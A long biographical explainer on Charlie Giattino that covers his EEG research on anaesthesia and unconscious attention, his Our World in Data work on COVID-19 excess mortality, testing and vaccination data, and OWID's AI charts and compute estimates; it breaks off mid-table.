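# Charlie Giattino: from neuroscience research to Our World in Data

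## Who is Charlie Giattino, and what did he study as a neuroscientist?

Charlie Giattino trained as a cognitive neuroscientist and worked from 2020 to 2026 at Our World in Data (OWID), a free online publication of charts, data and articles on major global problems. Max Roser, now a professor at the University of Oxford, started OWID in 2011, and the non-profit Global Change Data Lab publishes it. According to OWID's *About* page, Giattino joined as a researcher, later moved to the operations team and then led communications. In 2026 he moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an independent non-profit.

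Giattino has a Ph.D. in cognitive neuroscience from Duke University in Durham, North Carolina. Before joining Our World in Data (OWID), he also worked as a researcher at GovAI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at AI Impacts, a non-profit that researches the future of artificial intelligence. An older OWID staff page, *Our Team*, lists both jobs without dates.

His scientific papers list him as Charles M. Giattino. He is the first author of two papers with Duke colleagues, one in 2017 on older patients under general anaesthesia and one in 2018 on how people's attention moves towards things they do not notice seeing. The two studies used the same recording method but otherwise have little in common.

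### EEG and alpha-band power

Cognitive neuroscience is the study of how brain activity produces attention, memory, perception and other mental functions. The method in both papers is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up small voltage changes that large groups of nerve cells produce together. EEG can time these changes to the millisecond, but it can only roughly locate where in the brain they start.

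The raw signal is a mixture of fast and slow rhythms. A Fourier transform, a standard mathematical method, separates them and gives the strength, or power, of the signal at each frequency. Researchers group the frequencies into bands: delta (1–4 cycles per second), theta (4–8), alpha (8–12) and beta (12–30). The exact limits differ slightly between papers.

When a person is awake with closed eyes, power in the alpha band is strongest at the back of the head. Under general anaesthesia, it falls at the back and rises at the front. Nobody fully understands why, but most explanations involve the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to and from the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

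### Anaesthesia as a stress test

In *Intraoperative Frontal Alpha-Band Power Correlates with Preoperative Neurocognitive Function in Older Adults*, Giattino, Gardner and colleagues (2017) begin by noting that more than 16 million Americans over 60 have general anaesthesia each year. Up to 40% of them probably develop delirium, in which patients drift in and out of attention and their level of consciousness changes, or postoperative cognitive dysfunction, a separate syndrome that shows up as worse results on tests of memory and thinking. Both are associated with a higher risk of death within a year and with long-term mental decline.

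People whose memory and thinking are already poor before surgery have a higher risk of postoperative cognitive dysfunction, and perhaps of delirium, though the evidence on delirium was mixed in 2017. Hospitals could identify the patients who need watching by testing everyone before surgery, but they mostly don't. Even at $100 a test, testing 16 million patients would cost $1.6 billion.

The Duke group wanted a cheaper way to assess how well a patient's mind worked before an operation. Anaesthetists can already put EEG sensors on a patient's forehead to judge how deep the anaesthesia is, so if the same signal also tracked preoperative cognition, hospitals would get that information at little extra cost. The group reasoned that anaesthesia and surgery stress the ageing brain, much as a treadmill test stresses the heart, and might reveal its weaknesses. Frontal alpha power was a natural candidate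 because Purdon and colleagues had found that it falls with age under anaesthesia and varies widely among older patients. Nobody had checked whether that variation was related to cognition.

The patients came from a larger, ongoing Duke study. All were at least 60 and were having an operation of two hours or more, not on the heart or brain, followed by a night in hospital. Every patient received propofol, an injected anaesthetic, to make them unconscious, then either more propofol or isoflurane, a gas, to keep them unconscious. Seventeen patients wore a cap from which the researchers recorded 32 electrodes, but two of those recordings were unusable or incomplete. Another 38 wore only a standard forehead sensor, and 35 of them had usable data. The average age in both groups was 69. The researchers had no earlier study to help them estimate how many patients they needed, so they used those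 who enrolled between June 2015 and November 2016.

Before surgery, the patients recalled a short story, reproduced drawings from memory, repeated strings of digits, matched digits to symbols, and took Part B of the Trail Making Test, which involves joining numbers and letters in alternating order as fast as possible. The researchers used the results to score each patient in four domains, which were verbal memory, visual memory, executive function, and attention and concentration. Each patient's cognitive index was the mean of the four domain scores, on a scale where zero is average.

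To measure alpha power, the group cut the EEG into three-second pieces, ran a Fourier transform on them and averaged the power between 8 and 12 cycles per second. They converted the result to decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the power), so a drop of 3 decibels means about half the power. For the cap, they used up to two hours of data recorded during surgery. For the forehead sensor, they used one clean two-minute stretch per patient, chosen by someone who did not know the patient's test scores.

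They then compared the two measures with Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how closely the order of patients on one measure matches their order on the other. It equals 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Where the EEG came from | Patients | Correlation with cognitive index | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, front of the head | 15 | 0.593 | 0.022 |
| Cap, centre | 15 | 0.661 | 0.009 |
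| Cap, upper back (parietal) | 15 | 0.575 | 0.027 |
| Cap, back (occipital) | 15 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| Forehead sensor | 35 | 0.338 | 0.047 |

Patients with more alpha power under anaesthesia tended to have done better on the tests. The paper's title refers to the front of the head, the region the group had picked in advance, but the correlation was slightly higher at the centre. Delta, theta and beta power at the front did not correlate significantly with test performance.

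Both samples are small, so the correlations are imprecise. By the usual approximation, the 95% range around 0.593 in 15 patients runs from about 0.1 to 0.85, and the range around 0.338 in 35 patients runs from about zero to 0.6. The second sample adds support because it used different people and a different device and the result points the same way, but the true relationship could still be strong or close to nothing.

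Age may also explain part of the 2017 correlations, which were not adjusted for it. Alpha power under anaesthesia and average test scores both fall with age.

The 2017 paper did not measure delirium itself. Its argument was indirect, linking low alpha to poor cognition and poor cognition to later problems. Two such correlations don't guarantee a third. If alpha correlates with cognition at *a*, and cognition correlates with staying free of delirium at *b*, then alpha is guaranteed to correlate with staying free of delirium only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. With *a* at 0.593, *b* would need to be above 0.8. With *a* at 0.338, it would need to be above 0.94. Correlations that high would be remarkable for any test of cognition. Below those values, alpha might or might not predict delirium, so the link has to be tested directly. Giattino and colleagues acknowledged this and called for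 larger studies to test it.

They also asked why some patients have so little alpha. One possible cause was shrinkage of the frontal cortex, which would leave a larger gap between the brain and the electrodes. But a larger gap should weaken every band, and only alpha correlated with cognition, so they judged that shrinkage could not fully explain the low alpha. The remaining possibilities were a fault in the thalamus, in the cortex, in both, or in the communication between them. The argument about shrinkage seems weaker than the rest, because it depends on finding no correlation in the other bands, and a study of 15 patients could easily miss a moderate correlation.

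According to the paper, Miles Berger, an anaesthesiologist, and Marty Woldorff, who studies attention, conceived, designed and oversaw the study. Giattino wrote the manuscript with them. He was also one of five people who made the EEG recordings and one of four who analysed them, under Berger and Woldorff's guidance.

### What later studies found about alpha and delirium

Other hospitals soon reported similar results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reviewed the Duke result in *Electroencephalogram Features of Perioperative Neurocognitive Disorders in Elderly Patients*, alongside several others in which patients with poorer cognition had less alpha power under anaesthesia. In one group of 38 patients aged 65 and over, alpha power during the operation correlated with cognition but alpha power before the anaesthetic did not, which fits the stress-test idea rather well.

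Touchard, Cartailler and colleagues (2020), a Paris group, tested the link with a different measure in *Propofol Requirement and EEG Alpha Band Power During General Anesthesia*. They gave 42 adults the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short paper test, the day before surgery. Seventeen scored below 25, which they counted as cognitive decline. Under propofol, these patients had average alpha power of 5.6 decibels, compared with 8.9 in the others, and needed less of the drug to reach the same depth of anaesthesia.

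The Paris group then combined alpha power and propofol dose in one statistical model and measured how well it separated the two groups, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.88, but age alone reached 0.83. The patients with decline averaged 72 years old and the others 50. Propofol dose also contributed more to the model than alpha power did. The study measured decline that was present before surgery, so it supports the 2017 finding but adds no evidence about delirium.

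In *Cognitive function mediates the relationship between age and anaesthesia-induced oscillatory-specific alpha power*, Boncompte and colleagues found that cognitive function accounts for part of the link between older age and lower alpha power under anaesthesia. If that holds up in other populations, alpha power carries some information about a patient's cognitive function beyond what their age provides.

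The first direct evidence on delirium came from small samples. Tang and colleagues describe a study of 36 patients by Gutierrez and colleagues, in which those who developed delirium or a milder form of it had average alpha power of 4.4 decibels during surgery, compared with 9.6 for the rest. Tang and colleagues conclude that low alpha "may predispose patients to cognitive decline". Studies of this design can't show that, because low alpha could equally be a sign of a brain that was already vulnerable.

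Reese, Wright and colleagues published the closest follow-up to the 2017 paper, *Associations between anaesthetic dose-adjusted intraoperative EEG alpha power, processing speed, and postoperative delirium*, in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in July 2025. They pooled data from 82 patients in three Duke studies, with only a handful coming from the study that had supplied the 2017 patients. Giattino is not an author, but Berger, Woldorff and several of his other co-authors are.

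They changed the measure. A patient under a heavy dose of gas and a patient under a light one are not really comparable, so for every minute of surgery they calculated

adjusted alpha = alpha power ÷ (2.5 − dose)

where the dose is in age-adjusted units of minimum alveolar concentration, the standard measure for anaesthetic gases, and 2.5 is about the most that patients get in practice. Someone with 6 decibels of alpha at a dose of 1.0 scores 4. Someone with the same 6 decibels at a dose of 0.5 scores 3, since that brain held up no better under less gas. The formula has an oddity. Decibel values can be negative, and for a negative value the correction works backwards. Reese and colleagues do allow that a better formula may exist.

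Of the 78 patients with delirium data, 15 became delirious. Each one-unit decrease in dose-adjusted alpha power was associated with 1.44 times the odds of delirium (95% range 1.09 to 1.89). The AUC was 0.71 (range 0.55 to 0.87), and alpha power without the dose correction did nearly as well at 0.69. The group cites an AUC of 0.64 for the Mini-Mental State Examination, a common bedside test, and 0.79 for an index of age and other illnesses. The study therefore found the link that the 2017 paper could only suggest, but it is too weak for a doctor to rely on for a single patient.

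The link is also unadjusted, because there were too few cases of delirium for the group to correct for age, education or cognition before surgery. It is therefore unclear whether alpha adds anything to what a doctor would learn by testing the patient's memory and attention. Alpha was meant to replace that testing, which is expensive, and might still be worth using because it is cheaper.

The Duke group did have enough data to adjust the cognitive results for age, sex and years of education. After adjustment, lower alpha was still associated with worse results on timed tests of processing speed, but no longer with untimed tests of memory and attention. The group found no significant link with Alzheimer's-related proteins in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, though only 7 to 14 patients had abnormal levels, depending on the protein. The patients were unusually well educated, with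 a median of 16 years of schooling, and all came from one medical centre. The group has since begun a study of 250 patients that should allow the corrections it lacked the data to make.

### Attention without awareness

The second paper is about the relationship between attention and awareness. People usually notice what they attend to, but philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether attention and awareness can occur separately. Earlier experiments had shown that a stimulus people do not consciously see can still draw their attention. In *Neural processes underlying the orienting of attention without awareness*, Giattino, Alam and Woldorff (2018) investigated whether the brain goes through the same steps when an unseen stimulus draws attention as when a seen one does.

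They used a spatial-cueing task, in which a cue draws attention to one location and participants then respond as fast as possible to a target. The target appears at the cued location on valid trials and elsewhere on invalid trials. People respond faster on valid trials, and the difference in reaction time, called the validity effect, shows how much the cue shifted their attention.

The three authors next used object-substitution masking to hide the cue on some trials without removing it. In the usual form, as *Dissociations Among Attention, Perception, and Awareness During Object-Substitution Masking* describes it, four dots appear around an object at the same time as the object. If the dots stay on the screen after the object disappears, people become much worse at identifying it. The common explanation is that the visual system registers the object, but the lingering dots replace it before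 people can report it. The method suits this kind of question because it leaves the early stages of seeing largely unaffected.

The participants wore EEG electrodes throughout. The analysis used event-related potentials rather than alpha power. To get an event-related potential, researchers line up many stretches of EEG around the same event, such as the appearance of a cue, and average them. Averaging cancels out activity unrelated to the event and leaves the brain's typical response to it.

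Two such responses mattered in the experiment, the N2pc and the P1. The N2pc is a negative voltage over the back of the head, on the side opposite the object, about 180 to 300 milliseconds after the object appears. *Subliminal meaning-contingent attentional orienting*, a 2022 paper that summarises the experiment, describes it as a sign that the brain has selected the object and is attending to it. The P1 comes from an early stage of vision, and a larger P1 means a stronger sensory response.

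The validity effect was 61 milliseconds when participants were aware of the cue and 20 milliseconds when they were unaware of it, so the cue still moved their attention when they missed it. In the EEG, the cue produced an N2pc only on trials where participants were aware of it. But even when they had missed the cue, the P1 to the target was larger after a valid cue than after an invalid one, which means that the unseen cue boosted the sensory response to the target.

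Giattino and colleagues concluded that unseen stimuli can direct attention and improve sensory processing and behaviour, but by a different route from stimuli that people perceive. They offered a pathway below the cortex as an example.

The behavioural and P1 results support the first half of that conclusion well, because the two separate measures agree. The second half rests on a missing N2pc, which is harder to interpret. The unseen cue had only a third of the effect on reaction times, so a correspondingly small N2pc might have been lost in the noise. Scalp EEG also picks up little from deep structures, so the pathway below the cortex is a reasonable guess that this method cannot really check.

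*Dissociations Among Attention, Perception, and Awareness During Object-Substitution Masking* describes an earlier experiment that also used event-related potentials and the same kind of masking. In that experiment, the hidden object did trigger a measurable shift of attention, but it was the target people were looking for, while in the 2018 task it was a cue that came before the target. Perhaps the brain's selection response depends on whether people are searching for the object, though neither experiment shows this conclusively.

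It is unclear how either paper relates to Giattino's doctoral dissertation. The public record does not include the dissertation's title, its year, or his adviser's name. The Woldorff Lab's *People* page lists two of his co-authors, Zaynah Alam and Jacob Gardner, among the lab's alumni, but not Giattino.

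## What did he do on Our World in Data's COVID-19 data?

Giattino joined Our World in Data (OWID) as a researcher in 2020, but the staff pages don't describe how he came to join, so it is unclear when that year he started or what OWID wanted him to do. An early OWID staff list gives his topics only as "health, technology, and more". His earliest dated article there, from 29 June 2020, is about COVID-19.

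Edouard Mathieu, who joined as Head of Data in the same year, led the COVID-19 work. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Mathieu (2023) said that nothing else OWID had made came close to it in views, media mentions or citations. The team gathered figures that governments and research groups had published, rather than counting deaths or infections itself. It tried to make the figures comparable and explained what was wrong with them.

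### Excess mortality

Official counts of COVID-19 deaths depend on who gets a test and on what doctors write down as the cause. Excess mortality avoids both problems by comparing deaths from all causes with the number that would normally occur:

excess deaths = reported deaths − expected deaths

P-score = excess deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

A hypothetical country that records 1,200 deaths in a week when 1,000 were expected has 200 excess deaths and a P-score of 20%. A country ten times as large, with 12,000 deaths against an expected 10,000, has 2,000 excess deaths but the same P-score.

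*A pandemic primer on excess mortality statistics and their comparability across countries* (Aron, Muellbauer and colleagues, 2020) argued for the P-score over two other measures. The first, excess deaths per head, looks worse in countries with many old people, such as Italy, because a larger share of people die there in any year. The second, the Z-score, which the European monitoring network EuroMOMO published, divides excess deaths by the usual week-to-week variation (the standard deviation). If deaths vary purely at random, that variation is about the square root of the expected number. The small country above would then have a Z-score of 200 ÷ √1,000, or 6.3, and the large one 2,000 ÷ √10,000, or 20, for the same 20% rise. The article showed that real deaths are less random than that, so the distortion was smaller in practice.

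The P-score has limits too. It is a net figure, so a fall in road deaths can hide some deaths from the virus. It also does not fully remove the effect of age. In the six countries that Aron and colleagues examined, deaths rose by a larger percentage among people over 85 than among those of working age, which pushes up the overall P-score of a country with an older population.

The estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the baseline, which is itself an estimate of how many deaths were expected. OWID at first used the average for the same week in 2015–2019. That works if deaths are steady from year to year. If deaths are rising because the population is growing or ageing, the average is too low and the excess is overestimated. If deaths are falling, the excess is underestimated. The invented figures below illustrate the size of the error for a week with 1,200 deaths.

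| Deaths in the same week, 2015 to 2019 | Five-year average | Trend continued to 2020 | P-score from average | P-score from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960, 980, 1,000, 1,020, 1,040 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 20% | 13% |
| 1,000 every year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 1,040, 1,020, 1,000, 980, 960 | 1,000 | 940 | 20% | 28% |

Aron and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in June 2020, and by April 2021 Our World in Data was warning readers that the average might be "relatively crude". It kept the average until 20 September 2021, then switched to projections by Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak. They fit a regression model to each country's deaths in 2015–2019, which captures the seasons and the yearly trend, and extend it forward. Our World in Data said it switched because the average missed the trend, and named no outside critic. It left the old charts online. More than a year is a long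 time to keep a baseline with a known fault, though Karlinsky and Kobak only began publishing their dataset in January 2021.

A trend can also mislead, especially one drawn through five points. Kucharski uses Sweden as an example in *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?* Deaths there were unusually low in 2019, so a line through 2015–2019 slopes down more steeply than a line through a longer period, which makes the estimate of excess deaths higher. The new baseline was better than the old one, but it was still a guess at how many people would have died without the pandemic.

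Since the switch, the expected deaths have not been OWID's own estimates. In 2024, an article published by the BMJ described the excess deaths as OWID's estimates. OWID objected in its *Statement regarding the British Medical Journal article of 3 June 2024* (2024) that Karlinsky and Kobak had produced the data and OWID had only republished it.

Late reporting affects the other half of the calculation, the count of actual deaths. On 27 May 2020 Spain added around 12,000 deaths to its figures, going back to early March. England's cumulative P-score had been well above Spain's before the revision, and the two were almost level afterwards. Delays are normal even in rich countries. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* cites a 2016 US study in which officials had registered only 75% of deaths after eight weeks. If the invented country had registered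 75% of its 1,200 deaths, it would report 900, giving a P-score of −10% in a week when deaths were really 20% above normal. OWID therefore leaves out the latest figures when they are obviously incomplete.

It is hard to tell how much of this was Giattino's work. The June 2020 article is a guest post by two Oxford economists, Janine Aron and John Muellbauer, "alongside" Giattino and his OWID colleague Hannah Ritchie. It doesn't specify each person's contribution, but the earlier article it calls "our" is by Aron and Muellbauer, so the argument was probably mostly theirs. The later page on excess mortality has twelve authors. Besides Giattino, they are Cameron Appel, Diana Beltekian, Saloni Dattani, Daniel Gavrilov, Joe Hasell, Bobbie Macdonald, Mathieu, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Ritchie, Lucas Rodés-Guirao and Max Roser.

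### Estimating true infections

On 24 August 2020, Our World in Data released an article that Giattino wrote alone, *How epidemiological models of COVID-19 help us estimate the true number of infections*. Confirmed cases include only people who tested positive, but many infected people never took a test, either because they couldn't easily get one or because they had no symptoms. Estimates of the share of infected people without symptoms ranged from 10% to 70%.

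Several research groups had built models to estimate the infections that tests missed. Giattino compared four of these models, from Imperial College London, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the independent data scientist Youyang Gu, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

The first three are wholly or partly SEIR models. An SEIR model moves a simulated population through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious, and recovered or dead. How fast people move through them depends largely on the effective reproduction number, the number of others each infected person infects at a given time. To match the simulation to reality, the modellers worked backwards from deaths to infections using the infection fatality rate, the percentage of infected people who die. If 100 people die in a day, a rate of 0.5% means about 20,000 people caught the virus some weeks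 earlier, while a rate of 0.25% means about 40,000 did.

The London School's model starts from the case fatality rate rather than a simulated population. This rate is the percentage of *confirmed* cases that end in death, and the model corrects it for the two or three weeks between a positive test and a death. The modellers assumed that the rate would be 1.4% if tests caught every infection with symptoms. On that assumption, a country with a rate of 2.8% is finding only half of them, so 1,000 confirmed cases would mean 2,000 infections with symptoms. If half of all infections have no symptoms, the total is 4,000. The group published only the share of infections with symptoms that tests had found. OWID used that share to calculate total infections, in consultation with the group.

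| Model | Main data | Fatality assumption | US infections per confirmed case, late July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | Confirmed deaths, people's movements | Infection fatality of 0.6–1% in China and Europe, adjusted to each country's ages | Nearly 3 |
| IHME | Cases, deaths, tests and many other factors | Infection fatality from the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship (about 0.6%) and New Zealand | About 2 |
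| Youyang Gu | Confirmed deaths | Infection fatality of 0.2–0.4% in most of the US and Europe | More than 6 |
| London School | Confirmed cases and deaths | Case fatality of 1.4% | About 2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the fatality assumptions. Gu started from each region's case fatality rate and lowered his estimate to 30% of its initial value over three months, because treatment was improving and infections were shifting to younger people. Assuming a fatality rate of 0.3% instead of 0.6% doubles the number of infections implied by the same number of deaths. That would explain much of the threefold gap between Gu's and IHME's estimates, though probably not all of it.

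The modellers also had different aims. Gu wanted accurate forecasts, so he used machine learning to find the settings that best fitted the observed data. Imperial's model was for planning, mainly in poorer countries, and compared what might happen if governments tightened or relaxed their measures. It inferred changes in transmission from how much people moved around, an inference that would be wrong if, say, people kept going to shops but wore masks.

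The London School's low figure for the US looks doubtful. If half of infections had no symptoms, two infections per confirmed case would mean US tests were detecting nearly everyone with symptoms. The method attributes any fall in the case fatality rate to better testing, but the rate also falls when patients are younger or doctors treat them better. Giattino's article lists the ages of those infected among the factors the model didn't account for.

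Imperial and the London School assumed that confirmed deaths were the true number of deaths, and Gu assumed the same after the first few weeks of an outbreak. Excess mortality suggested that this was often wrong. If a third of deaths go unrecorded, a model that estimates infections from deaths will also miss a third of infections, even if it uses the correct fatality rate.

Giattino did not choose a best model. He suggested comparing the models' forecasts with later deaths, and their infection estimates with surveys that test people's blood for antibodies. The London School researchers had already compared their infection estimates with such surveys and found good agreement. OWID now marks the article as outdated. The article compares the models as they stood on 23 August 2020, and Gu stopped updating his model that October.

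### The testing database

A country that tests few people will find few cases, even if many people are infected. No international authority was collecting test numbers in early 2020, so OWID began doing so in March. *A cross-country database of COVID-19 testing* (Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues, 2020), published in *Scientific Data*, describes the result.

The team copied some figures by hand from press releases, government websites and officials' social media accounts. Where a government published its figures in a regular format, a program collected them every day. For a few countries, the team relied on volunteers and other groups who were already compiling the official data. Each day it checked three randomly chosen entries from those groups against the original source.

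The hardest part was that countries counted different things. Some reported tests performed, some samples tested and others people tested. Someone who takes three tests may count as three in one country and one in another, so the first country seems to test more even if it doesn't. Some totals also included tests still waiting for a result. The team labelled each series and noted what the numbers covered, rather than trying to convert everything to one unit. This was honest but left readers to decide which countries to compare.

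Governments also revised their totals. Poland, for example, removed 236,927 samples from its total on 8 August 2020. If a country published only a running total, the whole correction fell on the day it was announced, and in a few cases this made the daily number of tests negative. A seven-day average smoothed out some of these changes.

By 31 August 2020 the database covered 94 countries with 69% of the world's population. Hasell (2020), in *The Our World in Data COVID-19 Testing dataset has been published*, wrote that the UN, the OECD and the White House had used it. IHME also took its testing data for most countries from Our World in Data, so one of the four models in Giattino's August article used some data he had helped to collect. But test counts were only a rough guide to missed infections. Hasell and colleagues cite a modelling study in which tests per confirmed case correlated weakly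 (0.16) with the share of cases that countries found. Our World in Data stopped adding new testing data on 23 June 2022.

The paper has eight authors. Hasell, Mathieu and colleagues' *COVID-19 Testing*, a manuscript from July 2020, lists what each of them did. Giattino's entry is "Data recording, verification and analysis", the same as Beltekian's, Macdonald's and Ortiz-Ospina's. Hasell coordinated the database, Mathieu managed it, Ritchie coordinated the background research and Roser had editorial oversight.

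### The vaccination database

OWID started tracking vaccinations in December 2020 and collected the figures in much the same way. In May 2021, Mathieu, Ritchie and colleagues reported in *A global database of COVID-19 vaccinations* (*Nature Human Behaviour*) that the database included 169 countries by 7 April.

Dose counts did not show how many people had been vaccinated, since most vaccines needed two doses. Israel had given 118 doses per 100 people by that date, but 61.2% of its population had received at least one dose and 56.5% were fully vaccinated. The United Kingdom had given 46.7% of its people a first dose but fully vaccinated only 8.4%, because it delayed second doses to reach more people sooner. The United States had given 32.9% a first dose and fully vaccinated 19%. The United Kingdom and the United States had each given between 50 and 55 doses per 100 people, so a chart of doses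 alone would have shown them nearly level and hidden a large difference in policy. Some governments published only total doses, so the database could not show how many people in those countries had been vaccinated.

The team checked for impossible values and sudden jumps but did not audit the governments' reports, so a ministry's exaggerated figures could have entered the database. The World Health Organization still relied on the data for its official COVID-19 dashboard. In *The Our World in Data COVID-19 vaccination dataset has been published*, Ritchie (2021) also names the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the BBC as users.

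This paper also has eight authors and lists what each did. Mathieu led the study and collected the data "with input from" Appel, Giattino and Rodés-Guirao. Ritchie wrote the manuscript with input from all the authors. Ortiz-Ospina and Hasell did background research and edited the manuscript, and Roser managed the project. Giattino's part therefore seems to have been smaller than in the testing database.

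### Working hours and time use

Between November 2020 and January 2021, Giattino also worked on how people spend their time. His staff page at Our World in Data lists an overview of time use (29 November), an overview of working hours (1 December) and three shorter articles. Two of these report that average working hours have fallen dramatically over the last 150 years and that workers in richer countries tend to work fewer hours than those in poorer ones. The third, from 6 January 2021, is about how working hours are measured. Most figures come from surveys, which have limitations, and the findings in the other two articles depend on comparing such figures across countries or generations.

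## How did he come to cover artificial intelligence?

Giattino worked on artificial intelligence (AI) before he joined OWID in 2020, in research jobs at GovAI and AI Impacts. The evidence for those jobs is a single sentence in some versions of his staff profile. He returned to the subject at OWID, where he co-wrote the topic page on AI, which gathers the site's AI charts and articles.

The sentence doesn't give the dates or order of the jobs. His second paper from Duke appeared in 2018, so he probably held both jobs at some point between about 2018 and 2020. He could have started while still a student, though.

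Our World in Data has mentioned these jobs in only some versions of its staff page. It left them out of a version from 2021 or early 2022, which lists nobody who joined in 2022, and out of another from early 2023. They appear in a version from about the middle of 2023, which includes Veronika Samborska, whose photo file is dated 9 May 2023, and still lists Matthew Conlen as Head of Product and Design. They are also in a later version, in which Joe Hasell has Conlen's job, but Our World in Data had removed them by January 2026.

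The mid-2023 version also changed the order of his topics, from "health, technology, and more" to "technology, health, and more". OWID was building up its AI coverage at the time, which may have made a background in AI research worth mentioning. This is a guess, but it fits the dates. The 2026 profile describes his moves between OWID's teams and names no earlier employers, so its omission of these jobs is no reason to doubt that he held them.

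### What GovAI and AI Impacts studied

AI governance is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should make decisions about AI. Allan Dafoe was GovAI's founding director, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. In its annual report for 2019, the centre counted seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators.

Their subjects ranged widely. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about AI, and Zhang reported that an overwhelming majority wanted it carefully managed but disagreed about how to regulate particular uses. Other researchers proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share a large part of their profits if they ever became an extremely large part of the world economy. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps people prevent misuse more than it helps them commit it. In computer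 security, disclosing a flaw often favours the defenders, but the two researchers argued that nobody can assume the same of AI.

Some of the work was closer to what OWID does. GovAI reports that in 2020 Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that economic history points towards a sudden explosion of growth. The claim rests on the idea that, until the 20th century, the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which would mean that each doubling took half as long as the one before. Testing this requires estimates of economic output going back thousands of years.

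GovAI does not list Giattino as an author of any of its own reports, papers or opinion pieces for 2019 and 2020. He could still have helped with the research, because the lists include only authors. The 2019 report also mentions five summer fellows without naming them.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *AI Impacts*. The group studies when AI might reach human level, how fast progress would be around that point, how much warning people would get, and what the economic effects would be. It organises its work as posts, each about one question or body of evidence, and intends to keep revising them. Our World in Data's topic pages work similarly, so the format would have been familiar to Giattino.

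AI Impacts does not list Giattino among the 18 past contributors on its website. The list may be incomplete, or his time there may have been short. The AI Impacts team visited GovAI in 2019, but nothing connects him to that visit.

### Who made the topic page

Work on the AI page had begun by 2022. Our World in Data credits Julia Broden, a data analyst there that year, with helping on it. The page's suggested citation is dated 2023, and Giattino's author page dates it 21 September 2023. Our World in Data had already published five of its articles on AI by then, the first on 6 December 2022, so the September date may be that of a later version of the page.

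Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Edouard Mathieu, Giattino, Samborska and Max Roser as its authors. Giattino's name used to come first. A copy of the chart page *Number of articles* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) from 24 June 2025 cites the topic page with his name ahead of Mathieu's. By 2 November 2026, Mathieu's name was first.

The first three names in the old order are alphabetical, with OWID's founder last, so Giattino may have come first only because of his surname. The new order is not alphabetical. It may have changed because Mathieu manages the team that maintains the topic pages and Giattino had left research, but OWID gives no reason. Unlike the COVID-19 papers, the AI page doesn't list what each author did, so Giattino's share of the work is unknown.

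His name also appears in the citations of charts he may never have worked on, because OWID treats each AI chart as part of the topic page and cites the page's four authors with it. OWID last updated one of these charts, on the use of AI, in June 2026, long after he had moved to other work.

He helped with at least one of the related articles. In his March 2023 article on AI investment, Roser thanks Giattino, Broden, Hasell, Mathieu and others, but doesn't say for what.

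### Training compute

OWID mostly republishes other organisations' AI data, as it did with excess mortality. One main measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Companies often don't publish the figure, so somebody has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Topics* describes a research group that collects data on training compute, computer hardware and test results.

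For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ calculations.

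If a company keeps those numbers secret, researchers can start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the chips really achieved only 30%, that modest error in one assumption would lower the total by a quarter, to about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

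An error of that size barely shows on a chart of training compute, because such charts normally use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by ten instead of adding a fixed amount. The error of a quarter in the example moves the point by only an eighth of a step. On an ordinary axis, the largest recent models would stretch the scale so far that all the earlier ones would sit along the bottom.

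A logarithmic axis also turns steady doubling into a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time:

doubling time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(final value ÷ starting value)

If the largest models went from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ calculations in seven years, compute grew 10,000-fold. That is about 13.3 doublings in 84 months, or one every 6.3 months.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, not a measure of how good the model is. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, so two models at the same height on the chart may differ greatly in ability. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions, which matters more for models that work through a problem at length before they reply.

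Still, compute is central to how OWID explains recent progress. Its January 2025 article on scaling, as the topic page summarises it, attributes recent advanced systems more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. But OWID's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* attributes the growth of language systems mainly to technical advances, above all the transformer, a design from around 2017. A transformer processes a whole stretch of text at once, so it can use "money" and "safe" to tell that "bank" in the same sentence does not mean a riverside. The two explanations are hard to separate, since larger systems were worth building only because designs like this could make use of the size.

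### Test scores against human performance

Tests measure what models can do more directly. But one test may be out of 100 and another may have a top human score of 60%, so charts that compare AI with people on several tests often convert the scores to a common scale. The first AI system to take the test gets −100 and the human score is 0:

scaled score = 100 × (AI score − human score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

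When a line crosses zero, AI has overtaken the people in the comparison on that test. How far the line rises above zero is much less meaningful, as three invented tests show.

| Test | First AI score | Human score | Latest AI score | Latest on common scale | Highest possible on common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 95% | +10 | +20 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 80% | +50 | +100 |
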